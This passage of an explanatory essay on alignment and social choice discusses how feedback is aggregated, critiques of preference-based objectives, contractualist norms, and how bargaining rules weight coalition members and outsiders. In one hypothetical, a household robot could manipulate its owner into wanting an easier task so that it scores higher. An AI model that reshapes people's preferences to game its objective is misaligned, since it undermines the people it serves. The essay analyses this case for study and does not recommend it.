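Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers already face the questions social choice theorists study, including who gives feedback, in what form and how to combine it. The same questions arise if developers train a model to follow a written list of principles, because somebody has to write the list. Conitzer and colleagues expect that deliberately choosing a rule for combining feedback would be fairer, catch more factual mistakes and make people more willing to accept the system.

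Collecting more information from each person would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people there are and how common each type is. Developers could then maximise Nash welfare or protect the worst-off, which they can't do with only one comparison per person. The time people take to choose can also show how strong their preferences are.

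But a good voting rule can fail when a reward model has to apply it to new answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can score one answer above a second even if everyone who compared the two preferred the second. The model has a limited number of parameters, and changing one affects many scores, so it may fit the data better overall by getting a unanimous comparison wrong.

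Developers can also limit how much harm anyone may suffer when a joint objective is maximized. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, such as distance and need for a food charity. They show how to find the policy with the highest weighted total utility among those that leave no person or group worse off than random choice would by more than a set amount. They also show that people have no reason to lie about their preferences if each decision is put to a separate majority vote. Such votes don't measure how strongly people feel, so the essay tips would win again.

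### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target, so a better formula for combining them won't solve the problem. They accept that Harsanyi's theorem follows from its premises but reject several of those premises as applied to people.

One premise is that people can rank all their options. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy where they risk severe poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom may find neither option better. A slightly higher salary in the second country might not make them prefer it. A reward model has to score both options, so it will either rank them or treat them as equal. We could describe the person with several utility functions, like the pizza committee, but then we would need another rule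 to decide between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost.

Another objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment they choose. Suppose Mira takes the train instead of flying. She may care about the price or about the climate, and if the train is more expensive next time, which ticket a machine should book for her depends on her reason. More observations could reveal that reason, and a utility function could include price and emissions as separate features. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that this works for values such as honesty or helpfulness. To judge whether an action was helpful, we have to work out what somebody was trying to do, so a list of observable features may not be enough. The objection matters most when a machine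 acts in situations unlike those in its training data.

A third problem is that what people prefer for themselves can differ from what they would accept as a rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users if they would enjoy a model that can write out copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but many of them might still think authors should be able to refuse permission. Similarly, if most of the people who label data don't recognise antisemitic tropes, counting their judgements equally will produce a model that repeats those tropes.

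A defender of weighted sums could reply that the sum should include the authors' losses. This helps but doesn't remove the disagreement. Suppose copying a story raises the utility of each of 1,000 readers by 1 and lowers the author's by 500. Copying still raises the total by 500, but a rule that lets the author refuse would allow the author to block it. The dispute is then about whether many small gains can justify a large loss to one person, and better data about preferences won't settle it.

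### Keeping up with people who change

Even an objective that was accurate when developers trained a model can become outdated. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses what happens when the aims in use differ from those in training. Training makes a model concentrate on answers that score well under the objective's original weights. If those weights change later, the model may no longer produce the answers that would now be best, whereas a model that had kept a wider range of answers could choose differently. Developers can retrain the narrower model, but only after they notice the change.

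It is also unclear which changes in people's preferences the objective should follow. If Jon stops wanting the fence when he learns that its paint is poisonous, the robot should take this into account. Aiming at what people would want if they knew more could handle such cases, but preferences also change without people learning anything. People may grow to like a new kind of music, or stop wanting things that an oppressive society denies them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that in these cases neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed.

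A machine can also change a person's preferences. Suppose a robot will score 10 on Jon's present utility function if it mends the fence well. If it instead persuades him to care only about clean windows, which is an easier job, it might score 20 on his new one. A robot that maximises his future satisfaction will persuade him. One that considers only his present preferences won't, but it may also resist changes he would welcome. A joint objective therefore needs a standard for which influences are acceptable, and that standard can't simply come from preferences that the influences might alter.

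### Agreeing on norms instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms for its role that the people it affects negotiate and agree on. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should help its user without harming others. They call this approach *contractualist*, after theories in which moral rules get their authority from the agreement of reasonable people. People can agree on such norms without having a common scale for everything they value or trusting one central system to pursue everybody's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider such a system politically unrealistic and expect it to be much less efficient than a variety of separate systems because the calculations are so complex.

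However, an agreement also needs a bargaining rule and a starting point. Suppose Mira and Jon want to run their robot's floor polisher at midnight, which is worth $30 to them, while quiet is worth $50 to their neighbour. If the default is that people may make noise, the neighbour can pay them $40 to keep the polisher off, and both sides gain $10. If the default is silence, the polisher stays off without payment. In both cases the house is quiet and nobody is worse off than under the default, but the neighbour has $40 less in the first. To decide which arrangement is fair, we have to decide whether people have a right to quiet at night.

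Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that the starting position must be fair. They discuss two standards: mutual benefit from such a position, and rules that nobody could reasonably reject. They favour the second, which is more demanding. If people can't agree, they suggest using norms that people *would* agree to, or letting each party run its own system when this does little harm to others. Using hypothetical agreement requires a theory of what people would accept, which is partly a theory of bargaining. Letting parties run separate systems fails in the most dangerous cases, where one party's system can seriously harm everyone else.

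Contractualism therefore doesn't avoid the problem of weights, but it may make the problem easier. Mira, Jon and their neighbour could agree on quiet hours without agreeing on how much an hour of sleep is worth.

### Should better forecasts or more power earn more weight?

The formal models of coalitions give some members more influence for reasons that have little to do with how much their interests matter. Under Critch and Russell's rule, members gain weight when they predict well. Suppose two towns with equal starting weights share a machine that distributes emergency equipment. The upstream town puts the probability of a flood at 80%, and the downstream town puts it at 20%. If the flood comes, the upstream town will have four times the downstream town's weight. The machine will then send the last pump upstream even if it would do three times as much good downstream.

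The towns may have agreed to this, but the downstream town's children did not. The upstream town's forecasting success is a good reason to trust its next forecast, but it doesn't make a flooded house downstream matter less. For people who haven't agreed to bet, it seems better to use the most accurate forecast without changing their weights.

Nash's solution also rewards power at the disagreement point. A country that can easily manage without a treaty gets better terms than one that desperately needs it. The stronger country might otherwise refuse to sign, but this doesn't show that its citizens' interests count for more. Some of Alice's advantages may deserve respect, such as her freedom to go to a café instead of sharing a cake with Bob, but an advantage she gains from a new way to hurt him does not. The formula can't distinguish between these cases because it uses the utilities at the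 disagreement point without considering where they come from.

### Who speaks for people outside the coalition?

Bargaining gives nothing to those who can neither contribute nor threaten, unless a member cares about them. Whether a system seems aligned also depends on whom we include. Kierans and colleagues use a score for conflict in a population. If Mira, Jon and their robot all want to polish the floor at midnight, their score is 0, which means perfect agreement. If we add a neighbour whose goal conflicts completely with theirs, and everyone cares as much as possible, three of the six pairs conflict and the score rises to 0.5, even though the robot has not changed.

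The neighbour might still have some influence through Mira's sympathy. But if Mira sells her share of the robot to someone less considerate, the neighbour's sleep loses its weight in the joint objective, even though it matters as much as before.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest starting from everyone an AI system will affect and then choosing a representative sample, as some citizens' assemblies do. People could also elect representatives or delegate their feedback to someone they trust. Small children and animals would need others to speak for them. Someone would have to decide how much weight each representative gets. If every chicken counted as much as a person, the chickens' representative might outvote everyone else, but giving chickens no weight would make representing them pointless. Animals also can't tell us whether their representatives have reported their interests correctly. Representing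 people who aren't born yet is difficult too, because the coalition's choices may affect which of them will exist.

Limits on harm can protect some outsiders without giving them a share in every decision. Mira and Jon's robot could do whatever they agree on, as long as it makes no loud noise at night. This limit would hold however they divide the weights, even if one of them sold their share. But the neighbours need some say in setting it, because Mira and Jon have a reason to understate how loud the polisher is.
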